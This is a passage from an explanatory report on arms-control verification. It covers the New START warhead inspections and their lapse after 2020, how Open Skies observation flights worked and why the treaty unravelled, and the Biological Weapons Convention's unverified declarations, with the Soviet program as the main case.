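| Falsely declared missiles, out of 300 | Chance of finding at least one in a year | Chance over five years |
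|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.66 | more than 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.98 | almost 1 |

If each falsely declared missile carried two extra warheads, 30 such missiles would add 60 warheads, or about 4% of the treaty limit of 1,550, and three would add six. Inspections were fairly likely to expose the larger scheme within a year or two, but the smaller one could easily go undetected for five years. Six extra warheads are tolerable under a limit of 1,550, though they would not be under a ban.

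The calculation simplifies the procedure by treating the ten checks as random choices from the whole force. In practice, inspectors chose a base and then one missile there. They could not open a missile on a submarine at sea, and a visit to a bomber base used up one of the ten inspections without checking any missile. A cheating country could have put its extra warheads where inspectors were least likely to look. Inspectors could do better than chance if intelligence gave them reason to suspect a particular base. The calculation also assumes that inspectors would notice any wrong number they saw.

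A country that was cheating might understate the warhead totals it had to declare for each missile base twice a year, while telling inspectors the truth. Each missile they opened would then match the host's briefing, but the figures in the briefing would add up to more than the base's declared total. The host could claim to have added warheads since the last declaration, which the treaty allowed within its limit, but that explanation would be hard to believe if it gave the same one at every base every year.

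### What happened as the checks stopped

Starting in 2020, the system lost its parts one at a time, so the period resembles a natural experiment, though an imperfect one. Relations between the United States and Russia collapsed over the same years, which may have changed Russia's behavior as well as what the United States could see.

| Period | What the United States still received from Russia | U.S. finding on the warhead limit |
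|---|---|---|
| 2011 to March 2020 | Inspections, inventories, notifications | No refusal to certify Russian compliance |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | Inventories and notifications | For 2022: probably under the limit at the end of the year; any earlier excess not militarily significant |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | No treaty data; launch notices under the 1988 agreement | For 2024: no large excess, but perhaps a small one |
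| Since February 5, 2026 | Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | No limit in force |

The United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, but they kept exchanging notifications at the usual rate of about 2,000 a year. The running total rose from 21,727 in early 2021 to 25,449 on February 1, 2023. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists judged that notifications and national technical means had provided adequate verification in the meantime, though it hoped inspections would soon resume. Russia had just declared 1,456 deployed warheads, 94 below the limit, so a small undercount would not have hidden a breach.

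The pause in inspections was mutual until 2022. The United States was ready to resume, but in August Russia barred American inspectors and complained that its own inspectors did not have equal access. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* records the State Department's reply that sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming. In November Russia also called off a meeting of the commission the two sides used to settle treaty disputes. In January 2023, according to the Arms Control Association, the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance.

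That decision mostly concerned the refusal of inspections, which anyone could observe. The finding on warhead numbers was milder. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the department thought Russia was probably below the limit of 1,550 at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant. Russia was still sending inventories then, and had declared 1,474 warheads for March 2022, according to Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Yet the department would not rule out that Russia had exceeded the limit at some time that year. It may have doubted the declarations, or it may only have considered that warhead numbers could change between updates. Either way, the declarations did not settle the question once inspectors could no longer count the warheads on missiles.

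On February 21, 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms-control talks before Russia would resume. A State Department official said on February 27 that Russian notifications had arrived that day, according to ExchangeMonitor's *US still waiting for Russia to explain* (2023). Russia stopped sending them on February 28.

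The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes a response in two steps. In March the United States withheld its six-monthly inventory after confirming that Russia would not send one. On June 1 it stopped sending notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and said it would provide no telemetry. For the three months before that, it had kept reporting its missile movements to Russia, which reported nothing in return. In May it published its own totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, in the interest of transparency. Russia had no inspectors to verify these totals, which were only a small part of what the United States had withheld.

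The most informative finding covers 2024, the first full year in which neither side sent treaty data or allowed inspections. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, the State Department assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of that time. It could not certify compliance, although it did not think the violations threatened American security.

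The uncertainty came partly from poor information and partly from how close Russia was to the limit. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that American analysts could estimate Russian warheads to within 50 either way. If they estimated 1,400, they could be confident that Russia was complying. If they estimated 1,540, the true number could be as high as 1,590, so they could rule out hundreds of extra warheads but not a few dozen.

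The State Department also described the information it had lost. Analysts no longer had the six-monthly totals as an agreed baseline. They were no longer notified when a missile was removed from its launcher or a submarine unloaded its missiles before long repairs, which had helped them track changes in the number of deployed warheads. Without inspections, they could not count the warheads on any missile, and Russia had less reason to fear being caught making a false declaration. The department conceded that restoring all of these measures would not have removed every doubt about the exact number of deployed warheads.

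The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the Americans reached their 2024 finding through national technical means, and takes this as a sign of how capable satellites and other sensors can be. It suggests that future agreements might rely on cooperative use of such sensors, because Russia, China and the United States are unlikely to welcome inspectors any time soon. Ifft thinks satellites remain effective for monitoring silos, submarines and bombers, but he is less optimistic about deployed warheads, which he thinks are becoming harder to monitor without inspections.

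These views can largely be reconciled. The Federation proposes its scheme mainly for counting launchers and bombers, which are large enough for satellites to see, while Ifft is concerned with the number of warheads inside the missiles. The 2024 finding supports him on warheads, because in it the Americans admitted that they could not tell and did not claim to have detected cheating. Their high confidence about large-scale activity may also have come partly from what they already knew about how Russia normally ran its forces. They had received inventories for nearly twelve years, and their inspectors had visited Russian bases for nine of those years. A country that had never received any declarations would probably have been less certain with the same satellites.

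The evidence comes almost entirely from the United States. The State Department put further details in a classified annex, and it was judging Russia while the United States was arming Ukraine. Still, a government that wanted to exaggerate Russian cheating was unlikely to volunteer that it saw no large violation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the department's annual reports never recorded a breakout from the treaty's main limits, although in three consecutive reports the department could not confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout the year.

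### After the treaty

The two sides had already stopped exchanging data when New START expired, so the immediate loss of information was small. But the expiry also ended the treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's national technical means, including the satellites that had been the main remaining source of information. Either side can now more easily obstruct those satellites without breaking an agreement.

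The limits had also held down the number of warheads on existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could in theory increase the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800, and could realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Most of this would take many months or longer. Bombers would be quicker, since crews could take days or weeks to load hundreds of weapons already stored at American bomber bases. Apart from the bombers, much of the increase would be inside missiles that both sides already know about, where satellites are least useful.

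Neither government has announced such an increase. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one instead. Russian officials said on February 11, 2026, that they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

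American officials have been less definite. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, as indicating that the United States would expand its forces only "if directed by the President." Press reports described an informal understanding with Russia, but DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no such agreement. According to a Russian state media report, Vesti's *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said in July that the United States was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads. He added that it had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and re-equip some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons.

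The three-way dialogue announced in November has not changed this and has no timetable, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes. The Arms Control Association reports that on the morning of the announcement, President Trump said that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its buildup, and that this would be hard for him to do.

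Outside estimates can't easily show whether Russia is keeping its word. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. This is above the old New START limit of 1,550, but the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, so an estimate that counts bombers differently could exceed the limit without any violation. Under the treaty, both governments had to use the same definitions, and inspectors could check the declared number of warheads on a particular missile.

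Russia's pledge also depends on what the United States does, and Russia can no longer send inspectors to check. If Russian analysts wrongly concluded that the United States had loaded more warheads onto its submarines, Russia might abandon the limits, believing the United States had done so first. The United States could deny it, but would have no agreed way to open a missile and show the analysts were wrong.

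## Open Skies: observation shared by all parties

The parties to the Open Skies Treaty let one another fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over their territory, and any party could get copies of the pictures. By contrast, the United States owned the satellites that watched Russian missile bases and decided who could see their pictures. A state that accepts an Open Skies flight lets others observe it, under rules about what the visitors may carry and do. It makes no declaration that it could falsify, though it can hide things before the aircraft arrives or refuse to let it in.

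### From Eisenhower to Helsinki

At the Geneva summit of 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, so that each could see that the other was not preparing an attack. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea as espionage. His objection had merit, because the Soviet Union was the more closed country and Washington would have learned much more from the flights than Moscow would.

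President George H. W. Bush saw the same imbalance when he revived the proposal in 1989. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Open Skies Another Dying Arms Control Agreement* quotes him recalling that he expected the Soviets to learn little: "We had much to learn about the Soviet Union." But by then both countries had satellites, so Moscow had less left to hide, and Mikhail Gorbachev was promoting openness at home. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began talks in 1990, and governments signed the treaty in Helsinki on March 24, 1992. It could not take effect until every signatory with a quota of at least eight flights had ratified it, and waiting for Russia and Belarus delayed it until January 1, 2002.

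### One flight, step by step

If Norway had wanted to photograph Russian bases near its border while Russia was still a party to the treaty, it would have had to follow the rules in the official text, the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002).

Each party has a quota, which is the number of flights it must accept each year and also the most it may make itself. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus, which counted as one party. Germany, Britain and several others had 12, Norway had seven and Portugal two. The parties allocate the flights every year by consensus, and the first allocation gave Norway two over Russia and Belarus. No party may take more than half of another's quota, which leaves flights for smaller states.

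**Notice.** If the Norwegian team planned to land in Russia at 9 a.m. on Thursday, it would have to notify Russia by 9 a.m. on Monday and tell all the other parties at the same time. The notice identifies the aircraft and the people on it, and gives the flight's approximate length but not its route.

Norway would hand over its flight plan after landing. If it did so at noon on Thursday, Russia would have until 4 p.m. to accept the plan or propose changes, and the two sides would have until 8 p.m. to agree. The flight could start at noon on Friday and would have to finish by 9 a.m. on Monday. Russia could ask for changes because of the weather, the state of an airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but it could not put any place off limits. Norway could not circle over a target. Russia would know four days ahead that a flight was coming, but might learn the route only one day ahead.

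Every party has the right to help certify each type of aircraft and its sensors before anyone uses them. Russian inspectors would also examine the Norwegian aircraft before the flight, including the covers over its sensor openings. The covers stay on during the journey to and from the starting point, and the crew cannot remove them from inside. Alternatively, Russia could insist on providing the aircraft. Russia would then not have to worry about a hidden camera, but Norway might be given a poor one. The Norwegians would inspect the sensors, and Russia would have to provide the best equipment that the treaty permits.

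Russia could put two monitors and an interpreter on Norway's aircraft, plus a monitor for each station where the crew operates a sensor. No one may transmit the images during the flight.

The Open Skies Treaty limits photographic and video cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimeters. Objects closer together than that blur into one, but an analyst can still tell a tank from a truck. The limit is 50 centimeters for infrared scanners and three meters for radar. Cameras capture more detail from lower down, so each has a minimum flying height, and either side can ask the crew to fly over a test target on the ground to check the camera's resolution.

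Both sides watch as the crew seals the film, and the side that does not develop it can send two officials to watch the processing. If Norway's aircraft carried duplicate cameras, Russia would choose which of the two originals to keep, so Norway could not reserve the better one for itself. With a single camera, Norway would keep the original and Russia would get a copy made directly from it. Any other party could buy the same kind of copy. Within a week of leaving, Norway would send every party a report on the flight, signed by both sides.

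### Evidence held in common

A government that publishes satellite pictures reveals how good its satellites are, and other governments have to trust that it has not altered them. The Open Skies treaty avoids both problems. It allows only sensors that every party can buy, so the pictures reveal no secret technology. The country being photographed checks the camera, has its own people on the flight and keeps a copy of the pictures, so both sides share the same evidence. Russia could dispute what a photograph of its tanks meant, but it could hardly call the photograph a fake.

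The limit on resolution also makes it easier for a state to open its whole territory, since it knows how much the visitors will see. It puts small countries on equal terms with large ones, because the United States may not use a better camera than Norway's. Most parties had no observation satellites, and Woolf (2019), a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told Congress that these countries would benefit most. During ratification, some senators had worried that countries without satellites would gain pictures of American territory, which Russia could already photograph from space.

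A flight could also find things that a declaration had left out. Unlike START inspectors, an Open Skies aircraft could fly over a base that nobody had listed. But it could not see indoors, and the Congressional Research Service (2017) points out that a host could use the 72 hours' notice to suspend sensitive exercises or activities. The flights were therefore best suited to observing things too big to hide in a few days, such as an army gathering near a border.

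### Flights and disputes

The parties had made more than 1,500 flights by the end of 2019, a third of them over Russia and Belarus, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia. The total averages more than 80 flights a year. Disagreements go to a commission of all the parties, which meets in Vienna and decides by consensus. This can be slow. Russia restricted flights over Chechnya in 2002, and the parties did not resolve that dispute until 2016.

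Two later disputes did more damage. Kaliningrad is a small, heavily militarized Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometers, saying that a Polish flight had endangered airliners. According to Davis in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, other parties objected that this broke the treaty and reduced coverage of an important area. The treaty's text supports them. The parties had agreed on separate maximum distances for some outlying territories, such as Greenland, but not for Kaliningrad. In February 2020 Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States make a 505-kilometer flight there. Davis thinks Russia may have wanted to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty.

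The other dispute concerned Georgia. Under the treaty, aircraft must stay at least 10 kilometers from the border of any state that is not a party. From 2010 Russia applied this rule along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognizes as independent. Because Georgia is a party, the rule applies there only if the regions are separate states. Other parties could not accept the restriction without seeming to concede the regions' independence. In 2012 Georgia barred Russian flights over its territory, which is also hard to reconcile with the treaty.

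This dispute eventually prevented the parties from agreeing on quotas for 2018, and no regular flights took place that year. The treaty says that in such a deadlock the previous year's allocation for the state in question stays in place, but this rule did not prevent the halt in flights.

In 2017 the United States responded to Russia's limits by restricting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and stopping Russian crews from staying overnight at two air bases. Russia then reduced the number of airfields that American aircraft could use. In 2019 it refused to let an American and Canadian team fly over a military exercise, citing safety. Russia says the Americans turned down its offer of another time.

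The disputes Davis describes were about access, and none involved a faked picture, which suggests that the rules for producing the evidence worked fairly well. A state also could not hide a refusal of access, because the visitors knew which flight they had requested. But the other parties could not overrule the refusal, because the commission needed every party's consent, including that of the refusing state.

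### Withdrawal of the two largest parties

In May 2020 the Trump administration gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations. American compliance reports from 2005 to 2017 had expressed serious concerns without formally finding Russia in violation. The 2018 report, the first that the Trump administration wrote in full, formally found violations. Russia had by then limited flights over Kaliningrad for four years and along the Georgian border for eight, so the change was at least partly in Washington's judgment rather than in Russia's conduct.

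The American withdrawal took effect on November 22, 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions* notes that the United States would lose its access to the pictures shared under the treaty. But its NATO allies could still fly over Russia and might pass their pictures on. Russia therefore asked the remaining parties for binding promises not to do so and not to close American bases in Europe to its flights. The treaty already limited the pictures to treaty purposes, but Russia wanted an explicit ban on giving them to outsiders, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

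The request was reasonable, since the United States could otherwise have received pictures of Russia without accepting flights over its own territory. The way Russia pursued it was less reasonable. Talks on its proposal were already due in January, but on December 22 Russia gave the other parties until January 1 to agree. Sixteen European states refused but offered to continue the discussion. Russia began its withdrawal procedures on January 15, 2021. *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* (Graef) reports that Russian officials said during this process that they might reconsider if the United States rejoined the treaty. The Biden administration told them in May that the United States would not rejoin, and Russia left on December 18.

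The treaty still has 32 parties. Their representatives meet every month in Vienna and review the flight quotas each year, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. Bosnia and Herzegovina chaired a review conference there in October 2025 (Karimkhanov, 2025, *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna*). But the parties have few places left that they want to watch. NATO members don't conduct observation flights over each other, and Canada used to make more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus.

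Belarus is still a party, but it relied on Russian aircraft and has none of its own. One of its diplomats told the conference that the two withdrawals had cut the treaty's area by 80%, according to *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. He said Belarus had asked Germany and Romania about using an aircraft, and that they had replied that talks were impossible in current circumstances. He also said Belarus was staying to preserve the treaty, not for any benefit to itself.

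### Was it worth having?

Critics in the United States said that satellites had made the flights redundant. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* reports that most analysts never expected the flights to reveal much that satellites could not. By the treaty's last years, even commercial satellites had a resolution of 25 centimeters, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Aircraft still had some advantages, since satellites keep to fixed orbits and clouds block their view. But the critics were mostly right that the flights added little to what the American government could learn from satellites.

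The argument that satellites make the flights unnecessary is much weaker for countries without satellites. These countries can now buy sharper pictures from companies than the flights provide, which reduces their disadvantage, but Russia hasn't inspected the companies' cameras and doesn't get a copy of each image. Commercial pictures can therefore replace the information from a flight, but not the agreement that the pictures are genuine.

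It is harder to establish how much that agreement achieved. Woolf notes in *The Open Skies Treaty* that Ukraine invited extra flights in 2014, which helped monitor activity along its border with Russia. The flights gave other governments a view of the border that did not depend on American intelligence, but they did not stop the war or make Russia admit its part in it. Shared evidence may be better at informing third parties than at changing the behavior of the observed state.

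The public evidence gives little support to the critics' other claim, that Russia gained more than the United States. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that some American military and intelligence officials worried about better Russian optics, but the 30-centimeter limit also applied to new cameras, and American inspectors could check them. The United States also flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, and its allies made many more flights there. A count of flights doesn't measure what each side learned, though, and Russia may have used its flights better.

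The American withdrawal gave Russia an advantage under the treaty, at least on paper. A group of retired European commanders and defense ministers had warned that Russia would still be able to observe American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. In August 2020, during the notice period, a Russian aircraft flew over Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. Russia made little use of the advantage because it stopped its flights late that year.

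The defenders' best-supported claim is that the treaty helped America's allies. Graef (2020) notes in *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* that the United States often took European allies along on its own aircraft. When it announced its withdrawal, 12 European governments said they shared its concerns about Russia but would stay in the treaty, which they said had "clear added value". These governments had seen the images and had no obvious reason to favor Russia. The United States offered to make up for the loss by sharing some of its own intelligence with its allies. But American officials would select the images, Russia would not have inspected the satellites that took them, and the allies would probably need American permission to show them to anyone else.

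## Declarations that nobody checks: the Biological Weapons Convention

Countries report on their laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but the governments that receive these reports cannot check them the way Norway could photograph a Russian base from the air or an American inspector could count the warheads on a Russian missile. Satellites show very little of what goes on inside a laboratory. The Soviet Union submitted these reports while it was running the largest biological weapons program in history, so we can judge them by a real case.

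### A ban without inspectors

By the late 1960s Western governments considered germ weapons slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. President Nixon gave up the American program in 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban the weapons. The Soviet Union had long refused on-site inspections. The United States and Britain accepted a treaty without them, partly because they thought a cheater would gain very little.

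The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, bans making or keeping microbes in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It does not ban particular microbes, so a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may own the same strain and equipment and differ only in what their staff intend to do.

A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto and could block an investigation of themselves. The first complaint came in 2022, when Russia alleged that the United States was running military biological work in Ukraine. Russia's proposal for an investigation failed, with two votes in favor, three against and ten abstentions.

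The weakness of these arrangements became obvious after April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, but they had no right to inspect it.

At the treaty's second review conference, in 1986, the parties agreed to exchange information every year. In 1987, experts designed the first forms, which covered laboratories, unusual outbreaks and contacts between scientists. States were also to share their scientific publications. The third review conference, in 1991, added biodefense programs, national laws, past weapons programs and vaccine plants. The parties dropped the form on scientific contacts in 2011 and have not changed the others since.

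### What a state enters on the forms

Diplomats call each yearly set of forms a *return*. It covers the previous calendar year and begins with a cover sheet, on which a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. Form D was dropped, and the remaining forms kept their old letters.

| Form | What a state enters | What can stay out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| **A, part 1** | Each laboratory at the strictest containment level (BSL-4, for microbes such as Ebola virus): name, place, funding, floor area and the microbes it studies. A state without one gives the highest level it has | Individual laboratories at lower levels, where much work on dangerous microbes takes place |
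| **A, part 2** | The national biodefense program: aims, funding, contractors and facilities, with staff numbers and floor area | Work that the state does not regard as biodefense |
| **B** | Unusual disease outbreaks: the disease, the place, the time and the number of cases | The real cause, if the state gives a false one |
| **C** | Policy on publishing biological research, and lists of publications | Research that nobody publishes |
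| **E** | Whether the state has laws on biological weapons, on exports and imports of microbes, and on laboratory safety and security | Whether anyone enforces the laws |
| **F** | Offensive and defensive programs since January 1, 1946 | Anything the state leaves out |
| **G** | Plants licensed to make vaccines for people: name, place and the diseases covered | Plants that make animal vaccines or other biological products |

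No form covers current weapons programs, because declaring one would mean admitting a violation. A violator can list a weapons laboratory on Form A with its correct name, floor area and microbes, and lie only about its purpose, the one detail that would reveal the violation.

Daniel Feakes, who heads the UN unit that collects the returns, told delegates in August 2025 that the forms were not designed to assess compliance (transcript in United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025).

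Some errors are innocent, because states disagree about what counts as biodefense and key terms change meaning in translation. The forms are also out of date. Scientists can now do on a small scale what once took large production plants, so floor area and staff numbers are a poorer guide to what a laboratory could do. In 1987, news of outbreaks and scientific papers was hard to get from abroad, but both now appear online long before the declarations are due each April.

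### Who takes part and who reads the returns

For more than thirty years, fewer than half of the parties sent a return in any given year. More than half did so for the first time in 2021. Counts for 2023 differ, probably because late returns kept arriving. BWPP (2023), the newsletter of the BioWeapons Prevention Project, reported 100 returns by the end of November. A later academic count, which leaves out duplicate versions, gives 104, while CBW Events gives 106. The total rose to 113 in 2024, about 60% of the parties. By mid-August 2025 the unit had received 102 returns, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier, and Feakes expected another record.

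The United Nations figures show that the habit is spreading to new countries as well as growing stronger among old participants.

| | 2020 | By mid-August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **States that had never sent a return** | 62 | 35 |
| **Returns that arrived by the April 15 deadline** | 39 | 67 |
| **States sending their first return that year** | 1 | 9 |

Much of this growth seems to come from training. From 2022 to August 2025 the unit held 55 training events for officials from 145 member states. Donors paid for most of this, and Feakes warned that the gains could be lost if they stopped. One cause of low participation is therefore that many governments had nobody who knew how to fill in the forms, or nobody with the authority to demand the information from other ministries.

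The returns may have few readers. In late 2024 the unit polled officials who prepare their countries' returns. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 29% never looked at other countries' returns, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7%, about four people, read them regularly. The sample was not representative, and intelligence agencies may read returns that these officials ignore. Still, one would expect these officials to be the most interested.

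The unit counts returns but has neither the staff nor the authority to analyze them. Language is another obstacle, because states may write in any of the UN's six official languages. One estimate put the cost of translating all the returns by hand at about $1 million a year, nearly half of the convention's budget. The unit's website has offered machine translation since 2024, but at launch it translated only public returns.

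Most returns are not public. Outsiders could read only 31 of the 104 counted for 2023, and in 2025 about 65% of states again chose to restrict theirs to other parties. Some governments may not know that their returns are restricted, because a predecessor ticked the box years ago and nobody has looked at it since. Restricting returns keeps out academics and campaigners who might analyse them for free. It also removes one of the few risks of submitting a careless or dishonest return, that a local scientist or journalist will notice a missing laboratory.

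### What the people who use the forms think of them

The most systematic study of the forms is *BWC confidence building measures*, by Matthew Shearer and four colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, including 38 who worked on or with national delegations and 15 independent experts. The interviews followed a common guide but left room for people to raise their own concerns. The researchers then labeled each passage by topic and counted how often each topic came up, which helped them see what delegations and independent experts each cared about.

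The interviewees generally thought the forms did some good but fell well short of their purpose. Several said that states share only what they want to. Some thought a state was unlikely to reveal anything that others could not find elsewhere.

They also disagreed about whether states have to take part at all. In 1986 the parties described the measures as "politically binding". Some delegations take this to mean that a state must send a return, and others that it only ought to. Several interviewees pointed out that the parties adopted the measures by consensus, the same way they set their annual financial contributions.

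Most encouragingly, many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting information for the forms taught them about their own countries' laboratories. Officials found out which ministries and institutes were doing relevant work, got to know the people in charge, and noticed gaps in their laws. Biological research is spread over universities, companies, hospitals and several ministries, and a government may never have had a reason to put together a full list.

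This benefit is plausible because it does not depend on anyone else believing the return, or even reading it. But the evidence is what officials say about their own work, and 17 of the 23 delegation interviews were with states that regularly take part. States that gave up because they found the exercise useless are largely missing. The study did not compare laws or laboratory oversight before and after a state's first return, which would be more convincing evidence.

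A survey of this kind also helps only a government that wants to know the answer. It can find a university laboratory that the health ministry had forgotten, but officials who are hiding a weapons laboratory already know it exists. At most, the survey may make the secret harder to keep inside the government, since an honest official compiling the list might ask about a building that nobody will explain.

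The first return takes the most work, since officials can update it in later years. Of the 128 states that had sent a first return by 2020, 88 took part in at least half of the years that followed. Japan has therefore encouraged newcomers to start with a single form and add others over time. This seems sensible for a country with few laboratories and officials, but it makes the number of returns a worse measure of how much information states share, because a return may contain only a summary of the country's laws.

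### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. Soon after signing it, Soviet leaders expanded their weapons program and moved much of it into Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The program, which also included military and other institutes, grew to some 40 to 50 facilities and employed tens of thousands of people.

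The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the first round in 1987. It declared research laboratories, presented their work as defensive or civilian, and declared no offensive program. The 1987 forms made this fairly easy. They covered high-containment laboratories and research centers whose permitted work was closely related to the treaty, but did not yet cover vaccine plants, biodefense programs or past weapons work. A factory that could switch to growing anthrax in wartime therefore did not clearly fall under any of them. The Soviet government would have lied on the later forms too, but it would have had to tell more lies and make them more specific.

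Diplomats most often use participation statistics to describe the health of the declaration system, but these statistics do not show whether a state is violating the treaty. By this measure, Russia has been a model participant, although it is the worst violator in the treaty's history. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the other parties in August 2025 that it had taken part every year since 1987 and that it volunteers more information than the forms require.

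People who left the program exposed it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described a large offensive program that included work on antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. Western intelligence agencies had suspected a program since the Sverdlovsk outbreak but had not understood its size or Biopreparat's role in it. In 1992 Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States and gave a much fuller account.

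Pasechnik's information gave the American and British governments something definite to ask about. Their ambassadors raised it privately in Moscow in May 1990, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts had prepared cover stories and kept the visitors out of some areas. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, a staff scientist told the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory was working with smallpox. International rules allowed only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, to hold the virus. Senior officials quickly denied the scientist's claim. The visitors could not prove that there was a weapons program, but they had learned about smallpox work that the Soviet Union had not disclosed in four years of returns.

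The forms also failed to convince Soviet officials that the United States was complying. Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found the old weapons buildings empty or used for something else. The United States had ended its program more than twenty years earlier and had been submitting returns since 1987. Alibek had reasons to embellish this story after moving to America, but it is what one would expect if an honest state and a dishonest one could submit the same return. Soviet officials knew their own return was unreliable and had no reason to trust the American one more.

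### What Russia admitted in 1992

President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in early 1992 and banned it by decree in April. In May he said in an interview that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Soon after the interview, an American team studied the outbreak and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, a pattern that is very hard to explain by contaminated meat.

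Later in 1992 Russia filled in the new form on past programs. It admitted that the Soviet Union and then Russia had run an offensive program from 1946 until March 1992, which meant it had broken the treaty's ban for as long as the ban had existed. The form produced an important admission, but only after defectors had revealed the program and a new president had decided to end it.

American and British officials compared the account with what the defectors had told them and considered it seriously incomplete. In its compliance reports, the U.S. State Department has complained for years that Russia's returns since 1992 do not satisfactorily show whether it destroyed the items from the Soviet program or converted them to peaceful use, as the treaty requires. Since 2021 the department has also concluded that Russia still has an offensive program. Russia denies this, and the public versions of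 the reports give outsiders little evidence for judging the claim.

The 1992 return was still of some use to the people who distrusted it. It gave them an official account of events, with dates, to compare with other evidence, and it made it harder for Russia to claim that nothing had happened. But the comparison required a second source, which in this case was two senior insiders.

### The trilateral visits

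In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to settle their doubts by visiting each other's sites. They started with places outside military control. American and British teams went to Russian institutes and factories in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including pharmaceutical plants.

The next stage was to cover military laboratories, about which Western governments had their most serious doubts. The three sides could not agree on the rules for these visits, and the process had lapsed by the mid-1990s. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, in Kirov, Sergiev Posad and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), to the visitors.

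Reciprocity helped start this process because Yeltsin could present it at home as an exchange rather than an investigation of Russia alone. But reciprocity also gave Russia a way to resist. Russian visitors could raise suspicions about whatever they saw in American plants, so both sides collected grievances. Western visits to Russian military sites also depended on opening comparable sites in the West. Russian military leaders had probably never wanted the visits, and once the initial shock of the revelations passed, Western governments put less pressure on Yeltsin to overrule them.

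The visits failed because Russia could keep the most important places closed with little consequence, not because visitors can learn nothing from biological sites. The treaty did not oblige Russia to open those places, and the September agreement was a political statement with no means of enforcement.

### The protocol of 2001

By then the BWC's members were trying to write inspections into a binding agreement. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman had produced a full draft. It would have required states to declare certain facilities each year. A new international organization would have visited some of the declared sites, chosen at random, and a state could have asked for an investigation of any facility it suspected, declared or not.

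In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put biodefense secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, the United States also rejected it partly because American officials thought it would give the false impression that an international organization could verify whether a state had a weapons program. Developing countries complained that they would still face discriminatory export controls. The talks stopped, and at the review conference that December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

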